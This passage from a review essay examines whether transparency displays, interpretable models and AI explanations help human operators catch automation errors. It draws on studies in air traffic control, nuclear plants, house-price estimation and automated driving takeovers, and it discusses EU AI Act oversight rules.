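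In the third experiment, the automation carried out whole procedures and dedicated displays showed what it was doing, but this time the benefit did not appear. Skraaning and Jamieson advise caution about applying the transparency principle to automation that acts as an agent. Both the kind of automation and the way it was displayed to crews had changed, so it is hard to tell which explains the result. Van de Merwe and colleagues also found that results varied with how well designers had integrated the added information into the main displays.

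In a task with rapidly changing information, transparency may have no effect. *Supporting detection of hostile intentions* describes an experiment in which people did better with an automated aid than without it, but worse than the aid alone. Transparency made no significant difference on any performance measure. The researchers then abruptly removed the aid, which is a simple kind of takeover with an obvious failure. Participants showed little sign of having learned to do the task themselves, so a display can show operators what the machine is doing without teaching them to do it. This agrees with Bainbridge's view that people learn how a process behaves by acting on it.

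People may also use extra information mainly as a reason to agree with the machine. Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, note that more transparency usually helps people to use automation accurately but can also bias them towards accepting its advice. Both can happen in the same experiment. Suppose an aid gives 100 recommendations, of which 90 are right and 10 are wrong:

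| | Less transparent display | More transparent display |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice that the operator accepts | 80 of 90 | 88 of 90 |
| Wrong advice that the operator rejects | 6 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Correct decisions | 86 of 100 | 92 of 100 |

In this invented case, the operator makes more correct decisions with the more transparent display but catches fewer of the aid's errors. A researcher who reported only the total number of correct decisions would conclude that transparency had helped, although it had made the operator worse at responding to failures. If missing an error did much more harm than rejecting good advice, the more transparent display would be worse. Average accuracy is therefore a poor guide to whether a display helps with takeover.

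The same caution applies to *Transparent systems, opaque results* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2025), in which participants used an imperfect aid to avoid collisions between ships. In one experiment, some participants learned beforehand which features of the situation the aid used. They followed its advice more, and their performance improved as a result. Following the advice more is useful when the aid is usually right, but the result does not show that participants got better at noticing when it was wrong. In the other experiment, showing the aid's estimated confidence next to each recommendation brought no benefit.

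### An Army study that favours opaque displays

Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2025) reached a conclusion in *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* that seems to contradict the case for transparency. They tested 24 US Army aviators, who averaged about 2,590 flying hours. Each aviator had to do four tasks at once on a desktop simulator: respond to warning lights, answer radio calls, keep a drifting circle on a target, and balance fuel between tanks.

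An automated system could do any of these tasks. It estimated the aviator's workload from the combination of tasks in progress. When the estimate rose above an upper threshold, the system took over a task or suggested doing so. When the estimate fell below a lower threshold, the system gave a task back or suggested doing so. Vogl and colleagues call either change a handoff. In sessions with voluntary handoffs, a switch changed colour to suggest a handoff and the aviator decided whether to make it. In sessions with forced handoffs, the system made the change itself and the aviator could not undo it.

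Each aviator did four ten-minute sessions, one for each combination of the two kinds of handoff and two displays. The transparent display had a panel that showed the estimated workload and the thresholds for handing over tasks, and let the aviator adjust some settings. The opaque display had only the switches.

Vogl and colleagues concluded that the transparent display increased workload and that aviators had better comprehension and projection with the opaque one. They recommend opaque displays with voluntary handoffs as the default in demanding flight. But several of the averages in their own report point the other way:

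| Measure | Opaque, forced | Opaque, voluntary | Transparent, forced | Transparent, voluntary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception (0 to 1) | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| Comprehension (0 to 1) | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| Projection (0 to 1) | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.54 |
| Score on warning lights | 63.8 | 66.6 | 67.6 | 67.3 |
| Multitasking efficiency | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Workload, as aviators rated it | 61.1 | 61.8 | 62.2 | 59.9 |

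Higher numbers are better in every row except the last. (The report prints the warning light and multitasking figures with minus signs, because the researchers reversed them so that higher would mean more workload.)

Comprehension was somewhat better with the opaque display, as Vogl and colleagues say, but projection was about twice as good with the transparent one. Aviators also did better on the warning lights and on multitasking with the transparent display, although the researchers cite both measures as evidence that it added to the load. The aviators' ratings of their workload hardly differed between the displays. Mislabelled columns could not fully explain the mismatch between the results and the conclusion, because swapping the two displays would make the projection result fit the conclusion but make the comprehension result contradict it. Unless the researchers can explain the mismatch,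 their study is weak evidence against transparent displays.

It isn't strong evidence for them either. One question about projection, for example, asked how many seconds remained until the next request for a workload rating. An aviator could answer this well and still have little idea of what the automation was about to do.

Voluntary handoffs helped more consistently. With both displays, comprehension was higher when aviators decided on the handoffs themselves. This may be partly because one question was about which tasks had been automated in the previous round, and people tend to remember changes they made themselves. Perception, another level of situation awareness, was lower with voluntary handoffs.

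After a voluntary handoff, aviators also spent less time looking at the automated fuel task. Vogl and colleagues interpret this as well-calibrated trust. But the automation was set to score only about 80% on most tasks, and someone worried about failures might call it complacency. To find out which is right, researchers would have to make the automation fail and see which aviators notice.

No aviator had to recover from a system failure. The automation made small mistakes throughout, such as choosing a wrong radio channel, but it never stopped working or went seriously wrong after a long period of success. The handoffs also differed greatly from those in an emergency. Aviators got tasks back, or received a suggestion to take them back, when the system estimated that they had too little to do, whereas a real failure can return a task when the operator is already overloaded.

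### Why a display helps in one place and not in another

The results were probably mixed partly because the displays showed different kinds of information. The vertical display showed what controllers were responsible for, while the Army panel showed why the automation proposed reassigning a task. Only the vertical display let operators check directly whether the machine was about to cause harm.

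In the robotic arm experiment described earlier, a designer could have added a panel stating that the autopilot was following its planned path and giving the path's coordinates. Both statements would have been true on the run where the arm moved towards the table. An operator could have noticed the failure from this panel only if they knew that the planned coordinates were wrong. A panel showing the distance between the arm and the table would have revealed the danger whatever its cause.

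Displays of the machine's reasoning can be useful, but operators may overlook them because of the same complacency the displays are meant to counteract. By Wickens's formula, people look at a display more often if they expect something to happen there and if it matters for their work. A controller needs altitudes all day, so they have a reason to look at the vertical display even when the aid has never failed. A panel showing the machine's reasons matters mainly when the machine is doing something odd, which the operator no longer expects after months of reliable operation. They may therefore not be looking at the panel when they need it.

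The nuclear experiments suggest that information about the machine may help if it appears where the operator is already looking. The crews who benefited saw the automation's state for individual components, such as a pump they might already be dealing with. The most useful experiment would compare showing the same information in the main display with showing it on a separate panel, keeping the automation the same and then introducing a silent failure.

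Reading takes time as well. After a failure, extra information saves time only if:

time to read it + time to diagnose the failure with it < time to diagnose the failure without it

If a diagnosis would take 60 seconds without the information and 20 with it, and reading the information takes 15, the operator saves 25 seconds. That could help a controller who has two minutes before a conflict. In Tempe, the operator had 4.4 seconds. Reading an explanation of how the car had classified the pedestrian would have taken much of that time and drawn the operator's eyes away from the road.

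Operators who have little time to take over therefore need most of the information before the failure. They can get some of it in training, or by monitoring a simple display, though monitoring takes attention throughout normal operation. Pharmer and colleagues' results fit this idea, since information helped when people received it before the task but not when it appeared alongside the advice. But the information itself also differed, so timing may not be the reason.

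Another option is to let operators call up more information when they want it. Vogl and colleagues recommend this for demanding flight, and Tatasciore and colleagues tested whether people use automation more accurately when they can choose how much to see. Providing information on request reduces the reading load, but in a silent failure, an operator who doesn't suspect anything is wrong has little reason to ask for an explanation.

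People who start a handoff themselves can first finish what they are doing, look at the task they are about to take on and choose a quiet moment. Operators can't choose when a sudden failure happens, but a system could suggest a handoff while it is still working, for example before it enters conditions in which it often fails. This requires someone to know what those conditions are, so the benefits of voluntary handoffs may be hardest to get when a system's limits are unknown.

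None of these experiments compared a readable model with an unreadable one that did the same job. The air traffic and nuclear researchers changed what people could see, Vogl and colleagues changed the display and the handoffs, and Pharmer and colleagues changed the instructions in one experiment and the display in the other. Their results therefore bear on model opacity only indirectly, through the information a designer can or cannot put on the screen.

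Hilburn, Cocchioni and Bonelli built a machine learning aid for resolving air traffic conflicts and tested it with 34 controllers. They varied how much the aid showed about its advice and how closely the advice matched the controller's personal style. They report that this match affected how well controllers resolved conflicts and how readily they accepted the advice. Controllers may find it easier to judge a solution they could have thought of themselves, even without access to the model's reasons. But they could also more easily accept wrong advice in a familiar style, so a test of whether matching helps with takeover would have to include bad advice that looks like the controller's own.

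## Whether interpretable models and explanations help people catch errors

People might find it easier to tell when a system's advice is wrong if they can see why it gave that advice. Researchers test this by showing participants how a model works, or adding an explanation to its output, and counting how often participants correct its mistakes. Catching these mistakes corresponds to noticing a failure, which is only the first step of a takeover. Participants usually judge one case at a time, and the situation doesn't get worse while they think. An explanation that doesn't help under these conditions is unlikely to help in an emergency, and one that does help might still take too long to read in an emergency.

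### Readable models and explanations added afterwards

Researchers call a learned model interpretable when it is simple enough for a person to read, unlike an opaque neural network. Linear regression, for example, multiplies each feature of a case by a fixed number and adds up the results, so anyone with a calculator can reproduce its output.

Nobody can read a large neural network this way, so developers often use a separate method to explain its output afterwards. The method might highlight the words in a review that most affected the output. An explanation is faithful if it reflects how the network reached its output, but an unfaithful explanation can also look convincing.

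Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argued that people should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining opaque ones. She pointed out that an explanation that matched the original model perfectly would be a readable replacement for it. So an explanation that is simpler than the model must be wrong somewhere. If it matches the model 90% of the time, the user can't tell which 10% of the explanations are wrong.

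Even an explanation that predicts a model's outputs well may give the wrong reasons. US courts use a program called COMPAS to predict whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica built a simple model of COMPAS's scores that used race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. But race correlates with age and criminal history, so ProPublica's model could have approximated the scores even if COMPAS considered only those two. Rudin also shows an image classifier's explanations for two labels, "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute". Both highlight nearly the same parts of a picture of a dog, so they show which parts the classifier used but not how it used them.

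A readable model can help people see what it leaves out. COMPAS doesn't account for how serious the current crime is, so judges have to allow for that themselves. Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this. They could see the omission directly in a readable model, though they could also learn of it from a sentence in the manual.

For data in tables with meaningful columns, Rudin disputes the common assumption that interpretable models are less accurate than opaque ones. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%, and interpreting the results helped her team find mistakes in the data. She also cites a three-rule model that uses only age and past crimes, yet predicts new arrests as accurately as COMPAS does with more than 130 factors. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) restates her proposal that nobody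 be allowed to use an opaque model for a decision that deeply affects lives without proving that no interpretable model is similarly accurate.

This argument is strong for bail and credit decisions and weaker for tasks such as driving from camera images, where Rudin concedes that interpretability is much harder to define. Nobody has built an interpretable model that performs as well as a large language model, so anyone following her rule would have no replacement for many current systems.

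Another objection is that a busy operator may not understand a model even if it is readable. Rudin herself notes that people can handle only seven items at once, give or take two. The rules of an airliner's autopilot are readable, but many pilots don't know them. Experiments are therefore needed to test whether people benefit from seeing a readable model.

### A visible and a hidden house-price model

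Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four experiments with 3,800 online participants, who estimated apartment prices with help from a linear regression model. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment. Some participants could see the numbers inside the model, while others saw only its predictions. The model used either all eight facts or just two. The two-fact version worked like this:

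predicted price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet + a constant

In the first experiment, participants practised on ten apartments and learned the real price of each. Then, for another ten ordinary apartments and two odd ones, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and gave their own estimate. The oddest apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $700,000 for the second and third bathrooms, although someone with one bedroom has little use for them. A participant who noticed this should have given a much lower estimate than the model did.

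Participants who could see the two-fact model were the best at guessing its predictions. But on ordinary apartments they followed it no more closely than people with the hidden eight-fact model, although everyone would have done better on average by simply accepting its predictions. On the apartment with three bathrooms, people who could see inside either model corrected its error less than people who could not. The later experiments explored why:

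| Experiment | Participants | What was different | Did people correct large errors less when the model was visible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | New York prices | Yes, on one of the two odd apartments |
| 2 | 750 | Prices a tenth as high | Yes, on one of the two |
| 3 | 1,000 | People made their own estimates before they heard of the model | No |
| 4 | 800 | Half the people saw a warning that the apartment was unusual | Yes without the warning, no with it |

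Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think that the numbers inside the model distracted people from the apartment itself. The fourth experiment supports this, because the disadvantage disappeared when a red message pointed out the odd combination of rooms. In the first two experiments, guessing the model's prediction may also have pulled people's own estimates towards it, but the fourth left out that step and the disadvantage remained without the message.

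The harm was small. Judging by the test statistics, whether participants could see the model explained only about 1% to 3% of the variation in estimates for the apartments where it made a difference. The participants were also members of the public working with one kind of model, and an estate agent might have spotted the third bathroom at once. But there was no sign that being able to read the model helped.

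These experiments come close to the fair comparison that premise 3 requires, since both groups had the same predictions, the same errors and the same practice. The results support that premise fairly well, because people who could read the two-fact model were better at predicting its output and in that sense had a better mental model of it. But this did not help them catch its errors, which is a problem for premise 2. People can know what a model will predict without recognizing when it will be wrong. For example, a participant could correctly work out that the model would add $350,000 for a third bathroom without considering whether anyone would pay that much.

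The researchers designed the odd apartments after seeing from the model's numbers that it would overvalue bathrooms, which they say would have been harder with an opaque model. So readability helped the people who had time to study the model before anyone used it. They could have passed on what they found as a simple warning, much as an airline can turn an engineer's knowledge of an autopilot into training. The experiments can't show how much operators lose when a model is so opaque that nobody can find such flaws by studying it, because the researchers understood the hidden model just as well as the visible one.

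The results for the eight-fact model are a reason not to show people everything. In the first two experiments, people who saw its numbers were worse at guessing its predictions and at estimating prices than the other participants who had a model. This happened even though eight items is within Rudin's limit of seven plus or minus two, and participants had no warning lights or radio calls to deal with.

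### Explanations that make people agree

Explanations produced afterwards might do better, since they concern one output at a time. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* with 1,626 online workers. Some decided whether reviews of beer or books were positive or negative, and others answered logic questions from a law school entrance test. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions, which was about as accurate as the workers. This matters because when the AI is much better than the people, as it usually was in earlier studies, anything that makes people agree with it will improve their results, even if they understand nothing. In one earlier study on spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51.1% of the time, the AI 87.0%, and the two together 74.6%.

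One group saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and other groups also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation was a set of phrases highlighted either by a standard method for explaining opaque models or by one of the researchers. For the logic questions, it was a short argument for the AI's answer, even when that answer was wrong. Workers learned after each review or question whether they had been right. Those judging reviews earned an extra bonus only for accuracy above 90%, which they could not reach by always agreeing with the AI.

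On the beer reviews, workers alone were right 82% of the time. When they saw the AI's answer and confidence, they were right 89% of the time, which was better than workers or the AI alone. When they also saw highlighted phrases supporting the AI's answer, they were right 88% of the time. Explanations made no significant difference to overall accuracy on the other tasks either. On the beer reviews and logic questions, workers who saw an explanation for the AI's answer agreed with it more whether it was right or wrong, so they did better when it was right and worse when it was wrong.

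For the book reviews, however, explaining the AI's answer improved accuracy by about 5% when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that workers could easily see most of the AI's mistakes there, and so learned to rely on it less.

The researchers also tried showing workers the case for the AI's second most likely answer whenever the AI was less confident than usual. This was promising because 7 of the AI's 8 errors in each set of 50 reviews fell in the half where it was less confident. Workers did agree with the AI less in that half, but their overall accuracy did not rise significantly. The workers may have become suspicious without being able to work out the right answer, and nothing prompted them to question the AI's remaining error, made with high confidence.

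Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, 2024) tested whether explanations had an effect across 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23. Neither explanations nor displays of the AI's confidence made a significant difference. Because the analysis measured overall performance, it could have missed the pattern in Bansal and colleagues' results, where gains when the AI's advice was right cancelled out losses when it was wrong.

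People's skill at the task did matter. When they were better than the AI, the two together did better than either alone. In one study, people classified bird photographs correctly 81% of the time and the AI 73%, and together they reached 90%. In the same study, people detected fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy, the AI with 73%, and the two together with 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues think that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust their own opinion. If so, keeping operators skilled may help them catch more errors than explaining the model to them would. This is a problem for the most capable systems, because people supervise them on tasks the systems do better.

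### Results from 2025 and 2026

Later experiments have mostly found the same thing. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) had 240 people judge used-car prices with advice from an AI that combined photographs with technical specifications. Participants who saw written explanations made more accurate decisions, but the explanations made them follow the advice more whether it was right or wrong. Since the AI was usually right, following it more would improve accuracy even if nobody got better at noticing its errors.

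Some participants also saw what the AI had concluded from the photographs alone and from the specifications alone. When these two assessments agreed, participants followed the combined advice more, whether it was right or wrong. When the assessments disagreed, participants behaved as if they had not seen them. The extra information therefore did not make errors easier to find. The researchers had chosen the cars so that the AI was right 75% of the time whether or not the assessments agreed, so agreement was no evidence that the advice was correct. With many real systems, agreement would be some evidence, and following the advice more would be reasonable.

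Explanations can also make people more confident without making them more accurate. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants were right 49.8% of the time after seeing the AI's answer and 48.8% after also seeing its explanation, but their confidence rose. They knew the AI had been right about 76% of the time in the past, so their main problem was rejecting good advice, which the explanations didn't solve. In a fact-checking experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), over-reliance did not differ significantly among people who saw different kinds of explanation or none.

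The effect of an explanation can depend on the reader's experience with AI. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) looked at cases where the AI disagreed with a participant's first answer. When the AI was wrong and gave a written explanation, participants with no experience of AI switched to its answer 73.3% of the time, compared with 36.9% for experienced participants. But experienced participants switched to the wrong answer 59.0% of the time when the explanation was a bar chart. People chose for themselves whether to gain experience with AI, so the two groups probably differed in other ways too.

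The best recent evidence in favour of explanations is a meta-analysis of experiments with generative AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers, almost none of which were in their earlier study. People gained more from working with AI when it gave an explanation (p = 0.002). The researchers treat this result as exploratory because they compared many features of the experiments without correcting for multiple comparisons, and because experiments with explanations may have differed in other ways. The result also doesn't show that people caught more errors. If the AI is better at the task than the people using it, explanations that only make them agree with it more often will still raise their scores.

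### When an explanation makes the answer cheap to check

Fairly few explanations have helped people working with an AI do better than either would alone. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) proposes that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets people check the AI's answer.

Suppose that an AI says whether there is a way through a maze. If it says only "yes", people must either trust it or solve the maze themselves. If it also draws the path, they can follow the line and see whether it crosses a wall. Checking first saves time on average if:

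time to check < chance that the answer is right × time to do the task unaided

Suppose a maze takes a person 60 seconds to solve, and an AI suggests a path that is right 80% of the time. Checking the path saves time on average if it takes less than 48 seconds. If checking takes 10 seconds, and the person solves the maze alone whenever the path fails, the average is 10 + 0.2 × 60 = 22 seconds. The person also catches every path that crosses a wall. If the AI answers that the maze has no solution, that is harder to check, because no single line can show that there is no way through.

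Explanations that highlight words or list factors don't let people check whether a prediction is correct. A judge who sees the factors behind a prediction that someone will reoffend can only ask whether those factors seem reasonable, and they may well seem reasonable when the prediction is wrong.

Fok and Weld list 29 results from earlier studies. In five, the explanation let people check the answer, and in all five people and AI together did better than either alone. In 21 of the other 24, people and AI did not do better together. In the remaining three they did, but they also did so without explanations. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld already knew the results when they decided which explanations allowed checking. A stronger test would have someone classify the explanations before the experiments take place.

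They also argue that faithfulness hardly matters for these decisions. The line through the maze is useful even if the AI found its answer in some other way, because the person checks the line against the maze. This argument and Rudin's, which seem to conflict, mostly concern different users. Someone who wants to know whether COMPAS treats people fairly, or whether a driving system will cope with snow, needs the real reasons for its behaviour, and an unfaithful explanation would mislead them. An operator deciding whether to accept one recommendation needs evidence about whether that recommendation is correct.

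If Fok and Weld are right, operators may still catch an opaque system's errors where a designer can give them a quick way to check its output. The vertical display that helped air traffic controllers at a first failure did this by showing whether the proposed manoeuvre would bring two aircraft together. Opacity remains a problem for judgements that nobody can check in time, such as a prediction about what a patient or a pedestrian will do next.

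### What EU law asks of overseers

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems that it classes as high-risk, including many used in hiring, policing and medical devices. Under Article 14, providers must design these systems so that overseers can understand the systems' capacities and limits well enough to monitor them and notice when something goes wrong. Overseers must also be able to interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system safely. They have to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. These requirements apply "as appropriate and proportionate".

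These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that an amending law had moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, distinguish two roles for people. Some systems can't produce a decision without a person's contribution, as when a manager has to approve each one. Others act by default, and a person can step in to change the result. Baum and Laux place the oversight that the Act requires in the second group, and an operator waiting to take over belongs there too. They stress that overseers must be well prepared and able to intervene effectively, not just in a position to intervene.

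In *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) cite four conditions for effective oversight: the overseer must understand the system adequately, have the self-control to act on their own judgement, have the power to intervene, and share the aims of the oversight. They also list ways oversight can fail through no fault of the overseer, such as when there is too little time to react or when nobody could understand the output. They warn that the overseer can be blamed for a faulty system while it stays in use.

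Providers can probably meet some of these requirements without making a model interpretable. They can test a system and tell overseers where it tends to fail, although this is harder for general-purpose systems whose errors follow few patterns. A stop button is easy to supply, but it helps little if stopping is dangerous or there is no time to press it.

The Act requires only that overseers remain aware of automation bias, not that they overcome it. The experiments give little reason to think that explanations will help them overcome it, and some reason to worry that explanations will make it worse. The warning in the house-price experiments did help, but it identified the particular case that needed attention, so someone had to know in advance which cases those were. A general reminder that people trust machines too much does not identify which cases to check.

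A person can have full authority to override an AI and still oversee it badly. Suppose an AI gets 750 of 1,000 cases right, and a reviewer overrides 100 of its 250 wrong answers but also 150 of its right ones. Even if the reviewer corrects every wrong answer they override, only 700 decisions will be right, which is worse than leaving the AI alone unless its errors do considerably more harm than the reviewer's. These numbers are invented, but people and AI together did do worse than the AI alone with the fake hotel reviews. An expert with a good way of checking the answers might do much better.

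So a provider could comply with the wording of Article 14 and still have overseers who miss most errors. The most direct test would be to plant known errors among a system's outputs, as some airport security checks do with images of weapons, and count how many the overseers catch in normal working conditions. A provider could run this test even on an opaque system, and use the results to compare explanations, warnings and ways of checking before relying on any of them.

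## Taking over a car within seconds

A car at motorway speed can reach an obstacle within seconds of signalling its driver to take over. Most people in the experiments on explanations had far longer to judge a case. Driving is therefore a good test of the claim, part of premise 1, that operators have to understand the situation after a failure. If drivers recover well without knowing why the system disengaged, its opacity can do little harm in those seconds, though it may still do harm earlier, when drivers decide how closely to watch.

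### Which drivers may look away

The engineering body SAE International grades driving automation from level 0 to level 5. At level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road constantly and be ready to act at once. Tesla's Autopilot is a level 2 system. At level 3, the driver may read or watch a film while the car monitors the road, but must respond to a takeover request. *Adaptive Takeover Time Budgets in Conditionally Automated Driving* (Liang, 2026) reports that Mercedes-Benz gives drivers ten seconds to respond. A level 4 car must bring itself to safety if nobody responds, as long as it stays within the conditions its makers designed it for.

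Level 2 drivers have to notice failures that come without a warning, as the operator in Tempe was supposed to. Level 3 systems warn the driver when they detect that they have reached their limit, but if they fail to detect this, nobody may be watching the road.

Drivers don't always know which arrangement applies. In *Designing Human-Machine Interaction for Trustworthy Automated Vehicles*, Kim (2024) studied a car with several levels of automation on real roads and found mode confusion around changes between levels. In an online survey, Kim also found that respondents had no dominant view of how the driving was divided between driver and car after the driver intervened. Clearer rules and displays could reduce this confusion even if nobody understood how the driving model works.

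### How long drivers take

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 520 average takeover times from 129 studies with 4,556 participants. Takeover time ran from the takeover request, or from the critical event if there was no request, until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. The averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds. The slowest came from an experiment with a 60-second countdown, where drivers had little reason to hurry.

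Many of the studies compared two conditions that differed in only one respect, so Zhang and colleagues could estimate the effect of each difference in seconds. The last column converts their estimates into distance at 100 km/h:

| Difference between the conditions | Change in average takeover time | Distance at 100 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Long time budget instead of a short one | +1.35 s | +38 m |
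| Using a handheld device | +1.33 s | +37 m |
| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 s | −28 m |
| Takeover request instead of none | −0.58 s | −16 m |
| Watching or reading something hands-free instead of having no other task | +0.29 s | +8 m |
| Audible request instead of a purely visual one (five studies at most) | −1.41 s | −39 m |

Drivers take over more than a second faster when they are not holding a phone. The same is true when they hear the request instead of having to see it. Drivers who have taken over once before are a second faster. None of these differences concerns how well drivers understand the system, although the last may be partly because they have learned something about it. It could equally come from knowing what to do with the wheel and pedals.

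Takeover times have a long tail, so the average doesn't show how long the slowest drivers take. Conditions with slower averages also have more variation between individuals. Martens and Zhang (2020) point out in *Transition from automated to manual driving* that some participants could have taken much longer than their group's average, and that collisions are outliers in the distribution. A time budget that suits the average driver could therefore be too short for the people most likely to crash.

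Almost all of this evidence comes from simulators, and only five of the 129 studies used a real car. In *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026) compare it with 1,143 takeovers that four manufacturers reported from road tests, which took only 1.14 seconds on average. But professional test drivers are probably watching the road, so their times are a poor guide to how quickly a commuter watching a film would take over.

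### A fast takeover can be a bad one

Takeover time ends when the driver begins to act. Liang and colleagues, who reviewed 100 articles, define this as the driver's first deliberate input, usually turning the steering wheel more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal more than 10% of the way. A driver who jerks the wheel after one second has a short takeover time but may hit a car in the next lane, so researchers also measure takeover quality, including how close the car came to a collision, how sharply it braked or swerved, and how well it kept to its lane.

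Drivers who take over faster can do so less well. In one experiment in the review, drivers with a 5-second budget took over after 2.10 seconds on average, compared with 2.89 seconds for those with a 7-second budget, but they took over less well. Regaining full control can take much longer. *Why Do I Have to Take Over Control?* (Wiehr, Hirsch and colleagues, 2021) cites a study in which drivers needed around 40 seconds to control the car stably. At 100 km/h, a car travels more than a kilometre in that time.

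Many experiments use a 7-second budget, but Liang and colleagues report evidence that this leaves drivers with low situation awareness and may be too short for most people in real traffic. They propose that the car predict how long its driver will need and add a buffer:

time budget = predicted takeover time + buffer

The review uses the budgets that earlier studies recommended to calculate an average buffer of 6.00 seconds on top of an average takeover time of 2.65 seconds. This buffer depends on which budgets the researchers tested. Nine studies in the review's table compared two or more budgets, and six of them recommended the longest one they tested, so an even longer one might have done better.

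Earlier takeover requests probably help only up to a point, since drivers may take a very early one for a false alarm. Liang and colleagues suggest that outcomes improve as drivers get more time to take over, reach a peak and then slowly get worse. They propose only this general shape and call for experiments to measure it.

Liang, Kästle and colleagues (2025), in *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving*, studied how situation awareness contributes to the speed and quality of takeovers. In a simulator, 57 drivers each took over nine times on a motorway with a 100 km/h limit. Each time, the request to take over came seven seconds before the car would have run into a crash ahead, and the driver had to change lanes to avoid it. Drivers with better situation awareness responded faster, especially in their reflexive reactions. Takeover quality depended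 more on spare capacity, defined as the driver's ability minus the task's demands.

These results come from a model that predicted performance, so they don't prove that awareness or spare capacity caused it. The awareness was also mostly of the road and the coming manoeuvre, and a driver could be well aware of both without knowing how the automation works. Still, the results suggest that a message could help by directing attention to the crash, or do harm if understanding the message takes effort the driver needs for steering.

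### What an explanation costs in metres

Spoken explanations take time, and the car keeps moving while the driver listens:

100 km/h = 100,000 metres / 3,600 seconds = 27.8 metres per second

7-second budget: 7 × 27.8 = 194 metres

4-second explanation: 4 × 27.8 = 111 metres

If the driver listens to the whole explanation and then takes the average 2.72 seconds to act, the car will have travelled 187 metres, leaving about 8 metres to the obstacle. Hard braking on a dry road, at 7 metres per second squared, takes about 55 metres to stop a car from this speed, so the car would hit the obstacle at about 93 km/h. A driver who started to take over at the beep would have 119 metres left and could stop 64 metres before the obstacle.

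The car travels those 64 metres in 2.3 seconds, so an average driver could wait at most that long for an explanation and still stop in time. A driver who needs five seconds to take over would have no time for an explanation.

Drivers can reach for the wheel while a message is still playing, and steering around an obstacle may need less room than stopping. The car can also slow down during the message. But some drivers wait for the message to end. In *Investigating the Design of Information Presentation in Take-Over Requests in Automated Vehicles* (2021), Colley, Gruler and colleagues describe an experiment in which a few participants took over only after the warning sound had ended, which led to a crash in the simulator.

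A very short message takes much less time. Saying "obstacle ahead" takes about a second, during which the car travels 28 metres, and tells the driver where to look. The message describes the road rather than the system's reasoning, so a car that has detected the obstacle can give it even if nobody can interpret the car's model.

### Reasons before, during and after a takeover

A car can largely avoid this drawback by giving its reasons early. Wiehr and colleagues tested this with 23 people in a driving simulator, who played a number game on a tablet while the car drove itself towards roadworks. In every drive, a beep 15 seconds before the roadworks signalled them to take over. In one drive they heard only the beep. In the others they also heard a general notice 15 seconds before the beep, a reason straight after it, or a notice and reason together before it.

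In one scenario, the spoken explanation was that a car ahead had repeatedly changed lanes and its driver might be ill or drunk. Participants heard it in German, but the full English version has 35 words and would take about 14 seconds at 150 words a minute, nearly all the time left after the beep. One participant forgot to take over because the explanation was distracting.

Thirteen participants ranked the early notice with a reason first, and 16 ranked the beep alone last. The early notice seems to have mattered more than the reason. People ranked it almost as highly without a reason, and they reported less time pressure without one, averaging 2.5 on a 20-point scale compared with 5.4. The experiment was small, and all the participants were in their twenties. Wiehr and colleagues report people's preferences, trust and workload, but not how well they took over.

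Wiehr and colleagues cite an experiment in which early explanations of the coming manoeuvre led to faster responses and kept cars further from a collision. But a car can only warn drivers early about events it can predict. It can get the location of roadworks from a map, whereas the researchers consider it unrealistic to predict 30 seconds ahead that a nearby driver will run a red light.

A car can also explain its actions as it drives. Wiehr and colleagues cite a 2015 experiment with automatic braking, in which people preferred hearing why the car acted ("obstacle ahead") to hearing what it was doing ("the car is braking"). They drove worst when they heard only what the car was doing and most safely when they heard both, although hearing both also gave them more negative feelings. The car only braked for them, so the experiment does not show whether explanations help people recover from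 a failure.

Colley and colleagues summarise an experiment in which adding the reason "Fog" to a takeover request made drivers more comfortable but slower to take over. They don't say whether the slower drivers also took over more carefully, so the delay could be either harmful or helpful.

Their own experiment had 225 people watch a one-minute video of an automated drive, without having to drive themselves. Each of eight designs of takeover request was shown to 25 people, and another 25 saw no request. People with the most detailed visual display rated their own situation awareness higher than people without a request did, but their memory of the scene did not match that rating. Participants answered four questions about the scene, such as the colour of the vehicle ahead, and got 1.45 right on average. Those without a request averaged 1.72, and only one other group did better.

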